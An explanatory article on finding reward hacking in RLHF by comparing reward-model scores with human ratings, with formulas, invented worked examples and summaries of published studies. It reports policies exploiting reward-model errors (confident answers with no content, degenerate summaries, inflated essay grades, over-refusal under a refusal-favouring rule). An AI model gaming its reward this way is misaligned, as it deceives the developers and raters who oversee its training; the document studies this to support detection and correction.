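# Finding reward hacking through disagreement between reward models and human raters, and retraining on the corrected labels

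## Reward models, human ratings and what a gap between them can mean

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives an output, such as a chatbot's answer or a summary of an article, a numerical score that predicts how people would judge it. Developers train it on human judgements, then use it in place of people to train the policy, the model that produces the outputs. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use a reward model because training a policy takes far more judgements than they can afford to buy from human raters. A known weakness of RLHF is reward hacking, in which the policy learns to produce outputs that score highly but that people find poor.

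One remedy is to have people rate a sample of the policy's outputs. The developers then look for outputs that the reward model scored far above the human rating, correct the labels on those outputs, and retrain the reward model. The score gap is the difference between the score and the rating, with both on the same scale. A large gap may mean that the reward model is wrong, but it may also mean that a rater was in a hurry or that the score and rating weren't actually on the same scale. Much of the work is telling these cases apart.

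### Training a reward model

Most developers start from preference pairs. A rater reads a prompt $x$ and two outputs and picks the better one, $y^+$, over the other, $y^-$. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, points out that the chosen output need not be good or even correct, only better than the alternative on the screen. The reward model $r$ then has to turn many such choices into a score for each single output. It does so through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for rating competitors from the results of their matches, which makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two scores:

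$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The training loss, known as the Bradley–Terry loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

If the two outputs have equal scores, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred output scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss, which tends to raise the scores of preferred outputs and lower those of rejected ones.

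The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that nobody should read a raw score from a model trained with this loss as an absolute measure of quality. For example, a recipe and a sonnet that both score 4 may not be equally good.

The alternative is regression. Raters give each output a number, often from 1 to 5, and the developers train the model to minimise the squared error $(r(x,y) - h)^2$, where $h$ is that number. The model's scores are therefore already in the units of the rating scale.

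For some years nobody could tell whether regression or Bradley–Terry training was better, because the available datasets had either ratings or preferences. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected both for the same outputs and trained the same 70-billion-parameter model each way. On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model gives the better of two outputs the higher score, regression on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 per cent and the plain Bradley–Terry loss 91.5. A Bradley–Terry variant that weighted each pair by how strongly raters preferred the winner scored 92.7, or 93.7 when training started from the regression model. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) later found that regression did much better across a pool of base models, though its lead was much smaller for the stronger ones.

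Ratings and pairwise choices also record slightly different things. In the data of Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, raters asked to choose between two outputs with the same helpfulness rating still showed a consistent preference in 45.5 per cent of cases. A five-point scale is coarse, so a reward model may be right to score two outputs differently even when both were rated 3.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models that produce a written verdict instead of a number. These verdicts can also be compared with human ratings if they contain a grade.

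### Training the policy, and how reward hacking arises

Once the reward model exists, the policy $\pi$ generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The usual objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the policy before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The objective has an exact solution, in which each output's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) draws attention to the exponential. With $\beta$ at 0.5, scoring an output one point too high multiplies its probability relative to an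 accurately scored output by about 7.4.

Reward hacking means raising the reward model's score without raising the quality people wanted. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it more strictly. The stand-in reward must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and optimising the stand-in must yield a policy with lower true reward than the base policy had. The correlation requirement rules out cases such as optimising the exact opposite of what one wants. In their traffic simulator example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes under ordinary human driving, so speed looks like a sensible target. However, cars that maximise mean speed may block the on-ramps to keep other vehicles off the highway, as Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) describe in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*.

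A language model's output can get an undeserved high score for either of two reasons. The reward model may mispredict the raters, who would have marked the output down, because its training data contained few similar examples. Or the reward model may predict the raters accurately, but the raters themselves reward the wrong thing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions labellers who favour a longer response because it seems more helpful, or a confident one that is wrong. Lambert adds that raters may favour flattery and tend to judge an output by its opening words. Researchers disagree on whether both cases count as reward hacking. The distinction is crucial to the remedy because a comparison with human ratings can expose only misprediction. When raters share the error, the rating and the score are both high, so the gap is close to zero however bad the output is.

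### From sampled outputs to a retrained policy

The full cycle runs as follows.

1. Sample outputs from the current policy, several per prompt if the budget allows.
2. Score each output with the reward model.
3. Have people rate the same outputs without seeing the scores.
4. Convert scores and ratings to one scale and subtract the rating from the score.
5. Rank the outputs by signed gap, with the largest positive gaps at the top.
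6. Inspect the top of the list and get another rating where the existing one looks doubtful.
7. Give a corrective label, meaning a new rating or preference, to each output that the reward model misjudged.
8. Retrain the reward model with the new labels included.
9. Train the policy on the retrained reward model, then sample from it again.

The outputs have to come from the current policy because a reward model can agree well with people on the outputs it was trained on and fail on others. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition explicitly allows the stand-in and the true reward to differ by any amount on behaviour that the base policy rarely shows. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), says that strong optimisation moves the policy towards such behaviour. Ratings of last month's outputs could therefore agree closely with the reward model while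 this month's policy exploits an error that no rater has seen.

The survey also defines a "proxy gap" as true quality minus the stand-in reward. A hack makes the proxy gap negative and the score gap positive, because the two subtract in opposite orders. The score gap also uses a human rating, which can be wrong, in place of true quality, which nobody observes.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues automated a very similar cycle for simulated control tasks. They start with a handwritten reward function, train a policy on it, and collect preferences between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's. They use these preferences to fit a correction to the reward function, then repeat the process. Where the original function ranked a pair wrongly, their loss favours lowering the reward of the worse behaviour over raising the reward of the better one. The method needed substantially fewer preferences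 than learning a reward function from scratch. However, they simulated the preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula, so the raters' noise followed a known distribution and the raters had no shared biases.

### Putting scores and ratings on one scale

A regression model's score and a human rating can go straight into a subtraction. A Bradley–Terry score cannot, since its zero point and its spread are accidents of training. The simplest conversion is the z-score, which measures how many standard deviations a value lies above or below the average:

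$$\text{gap} = \frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)} - \frac{h - \text{mean}(h)}{\text{sd}(h)}$$

Laidlaw and colleagues standardise both rewards in this way when they define correlation, and they take the means and standard deviations from the base policy. That choice is worth copying because means from a batch that people rated before the policy's training began let an analyst detect a trick that inflates every score by the same amount. Means computed from the current policy's own outputs would hide the inflation, since the gaps would then average zero by construction.

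Percentiles are the main alternative to z-scores. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to put outputs in the right order, so its scores may be any increasing function of true quality. If that function stretches the top of the range, z-scores would show large gaps among good outputs even when the reward model had ordered them perfectly. Percentiles remove the stretching, but they also discard the distances between scores, so two outputs with nearly identical scores can end up far apart in rank. On a five-point scale, a large share of the outputs will also tie.

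Scores can be standardised within each prompt or across all prompts. The Bradley–Terry loss only compares answers to the same prompt, which favours standardising within each prompt. But this requires several rated outputs per prompt, which is expensive, and if the policy exploits the same flaw in every answer to a prompt, subtracting the average of those answers hides it. Standardising across prompts is cheaper and can catch that case, but it produces false alarms when the reward model happens to score all the answers to one prompt highly. Standardising against an earlier batch of rated outputs for each prompt would avoid both the hidden exploits and the false alarms, if the budget allows it.

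### Why a high score with a low rating is the dangerous direction

The ranking uses the signed gap because errors in the two directions have very different effects on training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed which outputs gain probability when a policy follows the gradient of an imperfect reward. In their simplest case, the logit of an output (the quantity that sets its probability) changes at the rate

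$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where $V$ is the policy's current average score. An output that scores below average loses probability. If it deserved better, the policy produces it less often and usually has other good outputs to turn to. An output that scores above average gains probability, and since $\pi(y)$ multiplies the whole expression, it gains faster as it becomes more common. An undeserved high score therefore feeds itself.

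Shang and colleagues make an exception for outputs that are among the best available, where a low score does harm. They also find that a low score for a mediocre output can help by keeping the policy from settling on it, and that an error on an output the policy almost never produces has little effect. The proofs assume a simplified policy, a single prompt and exact gradients, so they are more useful for setting priorities than for predicting how a particular system will behave.

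A second argument concerns best-of-N selection, in which a system draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Agrawal and colleagues take a reward model that only accepts or rejects. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that are correct and $\alpha$ the share of incorrect ones that the reward model accepts. If it accepts every correct output, then as N grows the chance of ending with a correct one approaches

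$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

When $p$ and $\alpha$ are both 0.2, that ceiling is 56 per cent, and more sampling does not raise it. If the reward model instead accepts no incorrect outputs but rejects half of the correct ones, the chance approaches 100 per cent, and the rejections only increase the number of samples needed.

Experiments agree with the theory. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) reports tests in which a model supplied its own reward signal and artificial errors were added to the reward. When the total amount of error was the same, errors that scored outputs too high were much more damaging than errors that scored them too low.

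Overscoring is also common in practice, at least among reward models that grade single steps of mathematical reasoning. One that Agrawal and colleagues tested accepted 69 per cent of incorrect steps. They attribute this partly to the training data. In one widely used set, 73 per cent of the steps are correct, although only 14 per cent of the complete solutions are. Their training method, which contrasts correct steps with plausible wrong ones, reduced the share of incorrect steps accepted to 47 per cent without new human labels.

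### Five outputs and three sources of a gap

The table below uses invented numbers. Four outputs answer a question about removing red wine from a cotton shirt, and the fifth is a limerick written on request. In an earlier batch, pooled over all prompts, the reward model's scores had a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0. Human ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, had a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0.

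| Output | Score | Rating | Score (z) | Rating (z) | Gap | What inspection finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Clear, correct method | 3.0 | 4 | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0.0 | Score and rating agree |
| B. Long, assured, full of headings, gives no method | 5.0 | 2 | +2.0 | −1.0 | +3.0 | Hack |
| C. Correct method in plain prose | 3.0 | 1 | +1.0 | −2.0 | +3.0 | Careless rating |
| D. Correct method in one line | −1.0 | 4 | −1.0 | +1.0 | −2.0 | Score too low |
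| E. Ordinary limerick | 5.0 | 3 | +2.0 | 0.0 | +2.0 | Mismatch of scales |

B and C have the same gap, so someone has to read the outputs to tell a reward hack from a rater's mistake.

Output E's gap is the easiest to explain. Suppose that limericks for this prompt had an average score of 5.0 and an average rating of 3 in the earlier batch. When scores and ratings are standardised within the prompt, the limerick's gap is zero. The wine question's averages match the pooled ones, so the other four gaps don't change. This kind of mismatch does not harm training, because a constant added to the score of every answer to a prompt cancels out of both the policy's objective and the Bradley–Terry loss. But it wastes raters' time and can push real errors down the list. Mismatches can also come from a stretched range of scores or from coarse ratings, and changing how prompts are grouped will not fix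 those.

Developers can check C's rating by asking two more raters. If both give it a 4, the median rating is 4 and the gap disappears. Had the developers relied on the original rating, their corrective label would have taught the reward model to score a good answer lower. Such mistakes are rating noise, the part of a rating that would change with another rater or on another day, and they are not rare. In the data of Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, agreement between raters' raw preferences was 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the procedure selects the largest gaps, it also tends to select the least accurate ratings.

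Adding more raters does not correct a bias they share. In the same data, raters chose the second output on the page slightly more often than the first, 41.6 per cent of the time against 36.5. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues think that stronger models may have written more of the second outputs, or that raters favour what they read last. Only the second explanation would make this a shared bias. A shared bias creates a gap between the reward model and today's raters when the people whose judgements trained the model had a bias that today's raters lack, for instance because the two groups worked from different instructions. The developers then have to decide which group they trust.

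The gap for output B remains after the scores are rescaled and after other raters also give it a 2, so the reward model is probably wrong. Good answers in its training data probably tended to have a confident tone and tidy formatting, and these features still raise the score when the answer is missing. A single output like this shows only a reward-model error. To call it a hack, the developers need to know whether policy training made such outputs more common. If answers in the style of B rose from 2 per cent of outputs before training to 40 per cent afterwards, while their ratings stayed low, the policy has learned to exploit the error.

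## Summaries and essays whose model scores rose while human ratings fell

Developers need both reward model scores and human judgements from several stages of optimisation to find out whether a policy has learned to exploit its reward model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI collected both for a model that summarises Reddit posts.

### Reddit summaries optimised to different degrees

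Raters read a post and two summaries and chose the better summary. Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model on these choices with the Bradley–Terry loss, then used the reward model to train policies. They varied the degree of optimisation by changing the penalty for moving away from the starting model. They measured how far each policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting model, which is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for an output divided by the starting model's. Penalty coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 gave KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0. The policy that moved furthest had a KL divergence of 250.

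Raters then compared each policy's summaries with reference summaries that the posters had written of their own posts. A policy's quality was the share of its summaries that raters preferred to the reference. The reward model also predicts this share, through the Bradley–Terry formula, so the predicted and actual shares can be compared directly.

Raters liked the summaries more after light optimisation, but their preference fell with further optimisation while the predicted preference kept rising. Eventually the reward model's predictions were anti-correlated with the raters' preferences. Stiennon and colleagues plot the turning point but don't give its value. The two policies they finally adopted had KL divergences of 18 and 14. This experiment used an earlier reward model, trained on about three-quarters of the final 64,832 comparisons, so a better reward model might have a later turning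 point.

The summaries from the policy at 250 are bad. One post complained that a landlord had not repaired a fridge for a month. Its summary opened "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with a misspelt plea for help. The summaries of posts about gymnastics, a work computer and old scars had nearly the same text with different nouns, though the rough gist of each post was still there.

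The pleas for help may come from a reward model error that Stiennon and colleagues found in a separate test. They added "What should I do?" to reference summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the unaltered summary higher only 34.3 per cent of the time, compared with 74.5 per cent for one with 6.7 billion parameters. The smaller model could have learned that a closing question signals a good summary, because about two-thirds of the posts in the dataset concerned relationships, and in many of those the writer asks for advice.

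### A simulated rater and two fitted curves

Finding a turning point with human raters is expensive, because the differences in quality are small and the measurement has to be repeated at many points. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, kept a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. To make scores comparable, they shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial policy's outputs averaged zero.

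They optimised in two ways, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning. The gold score first rose and then fell under both, and two formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

- $R$ is the average gold score after optimisation, with the initial policy at zero.
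- $d$ is the distance the policy has moved, which is the square root of its KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n sampling the KL divergence is exactly $\log n - (n-1)/n$.
- $\alpha$ sets how much the gold score gains per unit of distance.
- $\beta$ sets how quickly the gains shrink and turn into losses. It is unrelated to the $\beta$ that sets the penalty in policy training.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when $d$ is 2, which takes about 148 samples per prompt. With 60,000 samples, $d$ is about 3.2 and the gold score is down to 0.66, although the reward model's score is higher than it was at 148 samples. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls more gently,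 returning to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so they doubt that it holds near the start of training. They did not find a satisfactory formula for the reward model's own scores.

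Their explanation of the two coefficients matters for anyone who measures score gaps. Suppose first that the reward model's score is the gold score plus random noise. Choosing outputs with high scores then partly means choosing outputs with lucky noise. If both quantities follow independent normal distributions, each extra point of score brings on average

$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

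points of gold score, where $X$ is the gold score and $Z$ is the noise. With equal variances that is half a point. The gap between score and quality keeps widening in this case, but quality keeps rising too. A widening average gap is therefore not enough to show that a policy is getting worse.

The noise effect can't explain why the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues think it falls mostly because the policy moves to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data, where a feature such as length no longer correlates with quality. They interpret $\beta$ mainly as a measure of this failure, and the amount by which $\alpha$ is below the growth rate of the reward model's own score as a measure of the noise effect.

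Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the reward models barely did better than chance. Using four times as many distinct comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. Despite their difference in size, policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between the reward model's score and the gold score.

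A penalty on KL divergence helped only in the way that stopping training early would. It raised the reward model's score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so the gap between them widened. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

The experiment leaves out much of what makes human ratings difficult. The gold reward model always marked its higher-scoring output as the better one, so its labels had no rating noise. Gao and colleagues also say their main limitation is that the experiment could not capture a mismatch between the labels and what people really want, including hacks that deceive raters.

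Later work extended the curves to other methods and larger models. Direct alignment algorithms train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these algorithms when GPT-4's judgements of which output is better replace the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion on its labels. Their new formula, which also accounts for the amount of preference data used to train the reward model, explains 97 to 99 per cent of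 the variation in their results. It still fit when they added noise to the labels, which Gao and colleagues had not done.

### Essays rewritten over five rounds

Model scores and human ratings can also diverge without any update to the model's parameters. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one language model act as a judge, which graded an essay and wrote feedback, and as an author, which rewrote the essay in response. The judge's grade took the place of the reward model's score.

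Pan and colleagues started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rewrite each one over five rounds. The author and the judge each had access to either one or three earlier rounds, which made four settings, so each model produced 92 sequences of six essays, counting the original. The researchers also hired 23 human raters and assigned three at random to each essay. No rater saw two essays from the same sequence. The raters and the judge used the same rubric. They graded each essay from 1 to 10 overall and on conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style.

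Pan and colleagues defined reward hacking as a divergence between the judge's scores and the raters' scores. The judge and the raters used the same rubric, so different instructions could not have caused the divergence. For GPT-3.5, different scoring scales probably didn't cause it either, because the GPT-3.5 judge and the raters gave the original essays similar scores.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's overall scores climbed well above the raters' and stayed high, while the raters' scores dropped in the last round. The paper plots this divergence but does not give its size in points. GPT-4's scores were also higher than the raters', but the raters' scores rose in the later rounds. The GPT-4 result is still hacking under Pan and colleagues' definition, though milder. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, it would count only if the essays had become worse than the originals.

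To find out where the gap came from, Pan and colleagues gave the same essays to a second copy of the judge that had not seen the conversation. With GPT-3.5, this copy's scores stayed close to the human raters'. The gap also shrank until it was no longer statistically significant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, and it was wider when they shared three rounds than when they shared one. Pan and colleagues suggest that an author and judge with the same model and the same history misread the rubric in the same way. If they are right, having a fresh copy of the judge grade the final outputs would be a cheap check to run before paying for human ratings.

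The overall grade also hid differences between the parts of the rubric. GPT-3.5's scores agreed strongly with the raters' only on conventions, where both rose steadily. On depth, details and style, the raters' scores either stopped rising after the first round or fell in the last few rounds.

One of the printed sequences shows how small the edits could be. In the essay, a student describes learning to lead a choral speaking team, and the judge's feedback is that the essay needs deeper reflection. The author changes some words, such as "heavy rain" to "torrential rain", and adds two sentences at the end about trust and inspiring others. The judge's grade for depth rises from 7 to 9. The next rewrite leaves the text unchanged, but the grade for details falls from 9 to 7, so a single grade from the judge is noisy too.

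### Average gaps and gaps on single outputs

The curves in all three experiments are averages, which make a gap easy to detect because random errors in the ratings largely cancel. Suppose a rater's error on an essay has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If three raters score each of 92 essays and their errors are independent, the average rating in a round has a standard error of about 0.09 points. An average gap of half a point would then be clear evidence that the judge and raters had diverged. On a single essay, the average of the three ratings has a standard error of about 0.87 points, so a gap of half a point could easily be chance.

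Retraining needs labels on particular outputs, and a developer can't tell which ones from smooth curves of average scores. Gao and colleagues list the answers that a small reward model chose for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", as the number of samples grew. The gaps in the table are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Samples drawn | Chosen answer | Score | Gold score | Gap |
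|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 | −0.25 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 | +0.81 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 | +1.23 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 | +0.63 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 | +0.40 |

The score rises with each row, but the gold score rises, falls and rises again. The tornado has the largest gap between the two scores, so it is the obvious candidate for a corrective label. The last row is a problem because the right answer is a sponge, yet the gold reward model scored the pothole higher. Such mistakes may matter little when averaged over many prompts, but including this one in a list of outputs to correct would train the reward model on an incorrect label.

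Human judgements of single outputs can also become less reliable as a policy improves. Stiennon and colleagues' raters agreed with each other 70.8 per cent of the time when comparing two summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning, and 60.4 per cent of the time (with a standard error of about 6 points) when comparing two from the policy after reinforcement learning. Agreement between raters and the larger reward model also dropped, from 69.7 to 62.3 per cent. Both drops could mean that the policy's summaries had become more alike in quality, in which case many disagreements on single pairs would not be reward-model errors.

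### Reward gains on outputs that a stronger judge rejects

One way to connect the average to single outputs is to count how many of the outputs whose reward rose are bad. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* for models that take both images and text. In their main task, the model sees an image and a question and must answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. The policies were Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The rewards for this task were fixed scoring rules, not reward models trained on human judgements. One rule scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. A second rule also checked for keywords from a reference answer.

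Yao and colleagues judged true quality with Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model, rather than human raters because they had thousands of outputs from hundreds of versions of the policies to assess. The judge belongs to the same model family as the policies, so it may share some of their blind spots, and the hacks it misses don't appear in any of the figures.

Yao and colleagues report four measures:

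- The reward hacking rate is the share of all outputs that the judge classifies as hacking.
- The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share, but only among outputs that earned more reward than the model's answer to the same prompt before reinforcement learning.
- The reward-oracle gap is the average change in the judge's score, on a scale of 0 to 10, from before reinforcement learning to after it. Despite its name, the reward does not enter the calculation, and a negative value means that quality fell.
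- The worse rate is the share of outputs whose judge score fell.

Suppose a policy produces 100 outputs and the judge classifies 40 as hacking. If 50 outputs gained reward and 30 of those are hacks, the failure rate is 60 per cent among the outputs that gained reward, compared with 40 per cent overall, so the gains went disproportionately to bad outputs.

Yao and colleagues found this pattern under both rules, for the smallest and the largest policies. Under the rule that favoured refusals, the smallest policy's reward rose steadily while its average judge score fell by 0.98 points, and the judge classified 42.6 per cent of its outputs as hacking. The share was 48.1 per cent on ambiguous prompts, where it is unclear whether the model should answer or refuse.

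Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates new failures rather than just leaving old ones in place. The newly rewarded failure rate alone cannot establish this, because it counts any bad answer that earns a higher reward than the earlier answer to the same prompt, even if the earlier answer was also bad. Their conclusion is more convincing for the rule that favoured refusals, because the average judge score fell.

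Under the rule that also checked keywords, the average judge score rose at every model size. For the largest policy it rose by 0.22 points, even though 26.4 per cent of the outputs were worse than before and the judge classified 11.9 per cent as hacking.

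## Choosing which outputs human raters should check

Developers can calculate a score gap only after a person has rated the output, and a policy in training produces far more outputs than people can rate. They therefore need a quantity they can compute without raters to predict which outputs will have a large gap. The methods below use disagreement between the reward model and the policy, disagreement among several reward models, or a very high score.

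### Conflict between the reward model and the base model

*Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) compares the reward model with the base model (the policy before reinforcement learning). Its method is called SHF-CAS, short for Selective Human-in-the-loop Feedback via Conflict-Aware Sampling. The peer-reviewed version appeared in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference.

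The base model gives every response a probability. If the reward model scores a response highly but the base model finds it very improbable, the two models are in conflict. They are also in conflict if the base model finds a response probable and the reward model scores it poorly. The Proxy-Policy Alignment Conflict Score (PACS) measures this for a single response:

$$\text{PACS}(x,y) = \big|\,\tilde r(x,y) - \tilde \ell(x,y)\,\big|$$

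Here $\tilde r$ is the reward model's score and $\tilde \ell$ is the base model's log-probability for the response, both standardised so their scales are comparable.

A second measure covers all $N$ responses to one prompt. It looks at every pair of responses and asks whether the two models put the pair in the same order:

$$\text{K-T}(x) = \frac{C - D}{N(N-1)/2}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs that the models order the same way, and $D$ is the number they order in opposite ways. Liu and colleagues call this measure the Kendall-Tau distance, which is a confusing name because 1 means complete agreement and −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other.

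The algorithm uses both measures.

1. Draw $N$ responses to each prompt from the base model.
2. Calculate K-T for the prompt, and drop the prompt if K-T is not below a threshold $\tau$.
3. Calculate PACS for each response, and keep the prompt only if the average exceeds a threshold $\delta$.
4. If the remaining responses exceed the labelling budget, keep those from the prompts with the highest average PACS.
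5. Ask people to label the responses that remain.
6. Fine-tune the reward model on the new labels, then train the policy on the refined reward model.
7. Repeat with the new policy and reward model until no conflicts remain or the budget runs out.

Raters see all the responses to a selected prompt, including those on which the two models agree.

### One prompt with three responses

Suppose a user asks how to remove a tick, and the base model gives three responses. This example uses invented numbers, with scores and log-probabilities standardised within the prompt.

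| Response | Score | Log-probability | Score (z) | Log-probability (z) | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Pull it out steadily with tweezers | 1 | −40 | 0.00 | +1.22 | 1.22 |
| B. Long, warm reassurance with no method | 3 | −80 | +1.22 | −1.22 | 2.45 |
| C. Hold a lit match to it | −1 | −60 | −1.22 | 0.00 | 1.22 |

The average PACS is 1.63. Both models rank A above C, but they order A and B differently, and also B and C, so K-T is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33. With $\delta$ at 1.6 and $\tau$ at 0, the prompt passes both tests and all three responses go to raters. If the raters give A a 5, B a 2 and C a 1, the developers have found an undeserved high score.

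Suppose the base model had given B the highest probability, A the next highest and C the lowest, with the same spacing. Every PACS would be 0 and K-T would be 1. No rater would see B, even though it would be just as bad and its score just as wrong.

### Results on safety and helpfulness

Liu and colleagues tested the method on one safety task and one helpfulness task. For safety they used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 82,000 response pairs in 19 categories of harm, with human labels for the safer response. They fine-tuned a 6.9-billion-parameter base policy on seven categories and trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on eight, one of which the policy also used. For helpfulness they used Anthropic's dataset of 161,000 training comparisons, giving the policy and the reward model separate 30 per cent portions that shared some prompts.

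In place of human raters, larger reward models labelled the selected responses in one set of runs and OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled them in another. Liu and colleagues set no limit on labelling and ran a single round of refinement to show the effect of the thresholds. They report results by threshold, not by number of labels, so a developer can't use them to estimate what 1,000 labels would achieve.

The first of three baselines trained the policy on the original reward model with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The second, RSO, drew responses and filtered them by the original reward model's score. The third used as many responses as SHF-CAS selected, but chose them at random. The table gives the average score from a stronger reward model at each task's best threshold, which was 1.6 for safety and 1.5 for helpfulness. The SHF-CAS and random rows use labels from the larger reward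 models.

| Method | Safety (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, original reward model | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| RSO | 2.84 | −1.02 |
| Random selection | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| SHF-CAS | −2.90 | 3.36 |

SHF-CAS beat random selection at every threshold on both tasks. However, random selection achieved 67 per cent of SHF-CAS's improvement over PPO on safety and 59 per cent on helpfulness. Most of the gain came from getting labels from a better judge, and a smaller part came from choosing which outputs to label.

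Liu and colleagues also conclude that higher thresholds find more useful conflicts, because results improved as $\delta$ rose even though fewer responses qualified. The random baseline makes this doubtful. Raising $\delta$ affects the baseline only by shrinking its random sample, and fewer random labels should not make a policy much safer. Yet raising $\delta$ from 1.5 to 1.6 improved the baseline's safety score from 2.29 to −0.64. The cause could be variation between training runs, or harm from fine-tuning a small reward model for too long. Either could also explain part of the improvement in SHF-CAS.

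The same reward models supplied both the labels and the final scores in these runs, which could favour methods that use their labels. Labels from GPT-4o gave similar results, with −3.53 on safety and 3.31 on helpfulness, so any such bias probably doesn't fully explain the results. The conflict measures taken after training are harder to interpret. At a threshold of 1.4 on the safety task, average PACS fell to 0.0003, which suggests almost perfect agreement, but K-T was 0.0019, which suggests no agreement.

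### Whether conflict means shared ignorance

When the policy and the reward model disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Liu and colleagues justify the method by arguing that these conflicts often mark shared ignorance, where neither model has learned enough to judge the response. However, they sort their own examples of conflict into four kinds, and in two of them the reward model was right. Labeling those responses may help show what the policy has yet to learn, but it won't correct the reward model, which made no error on them.

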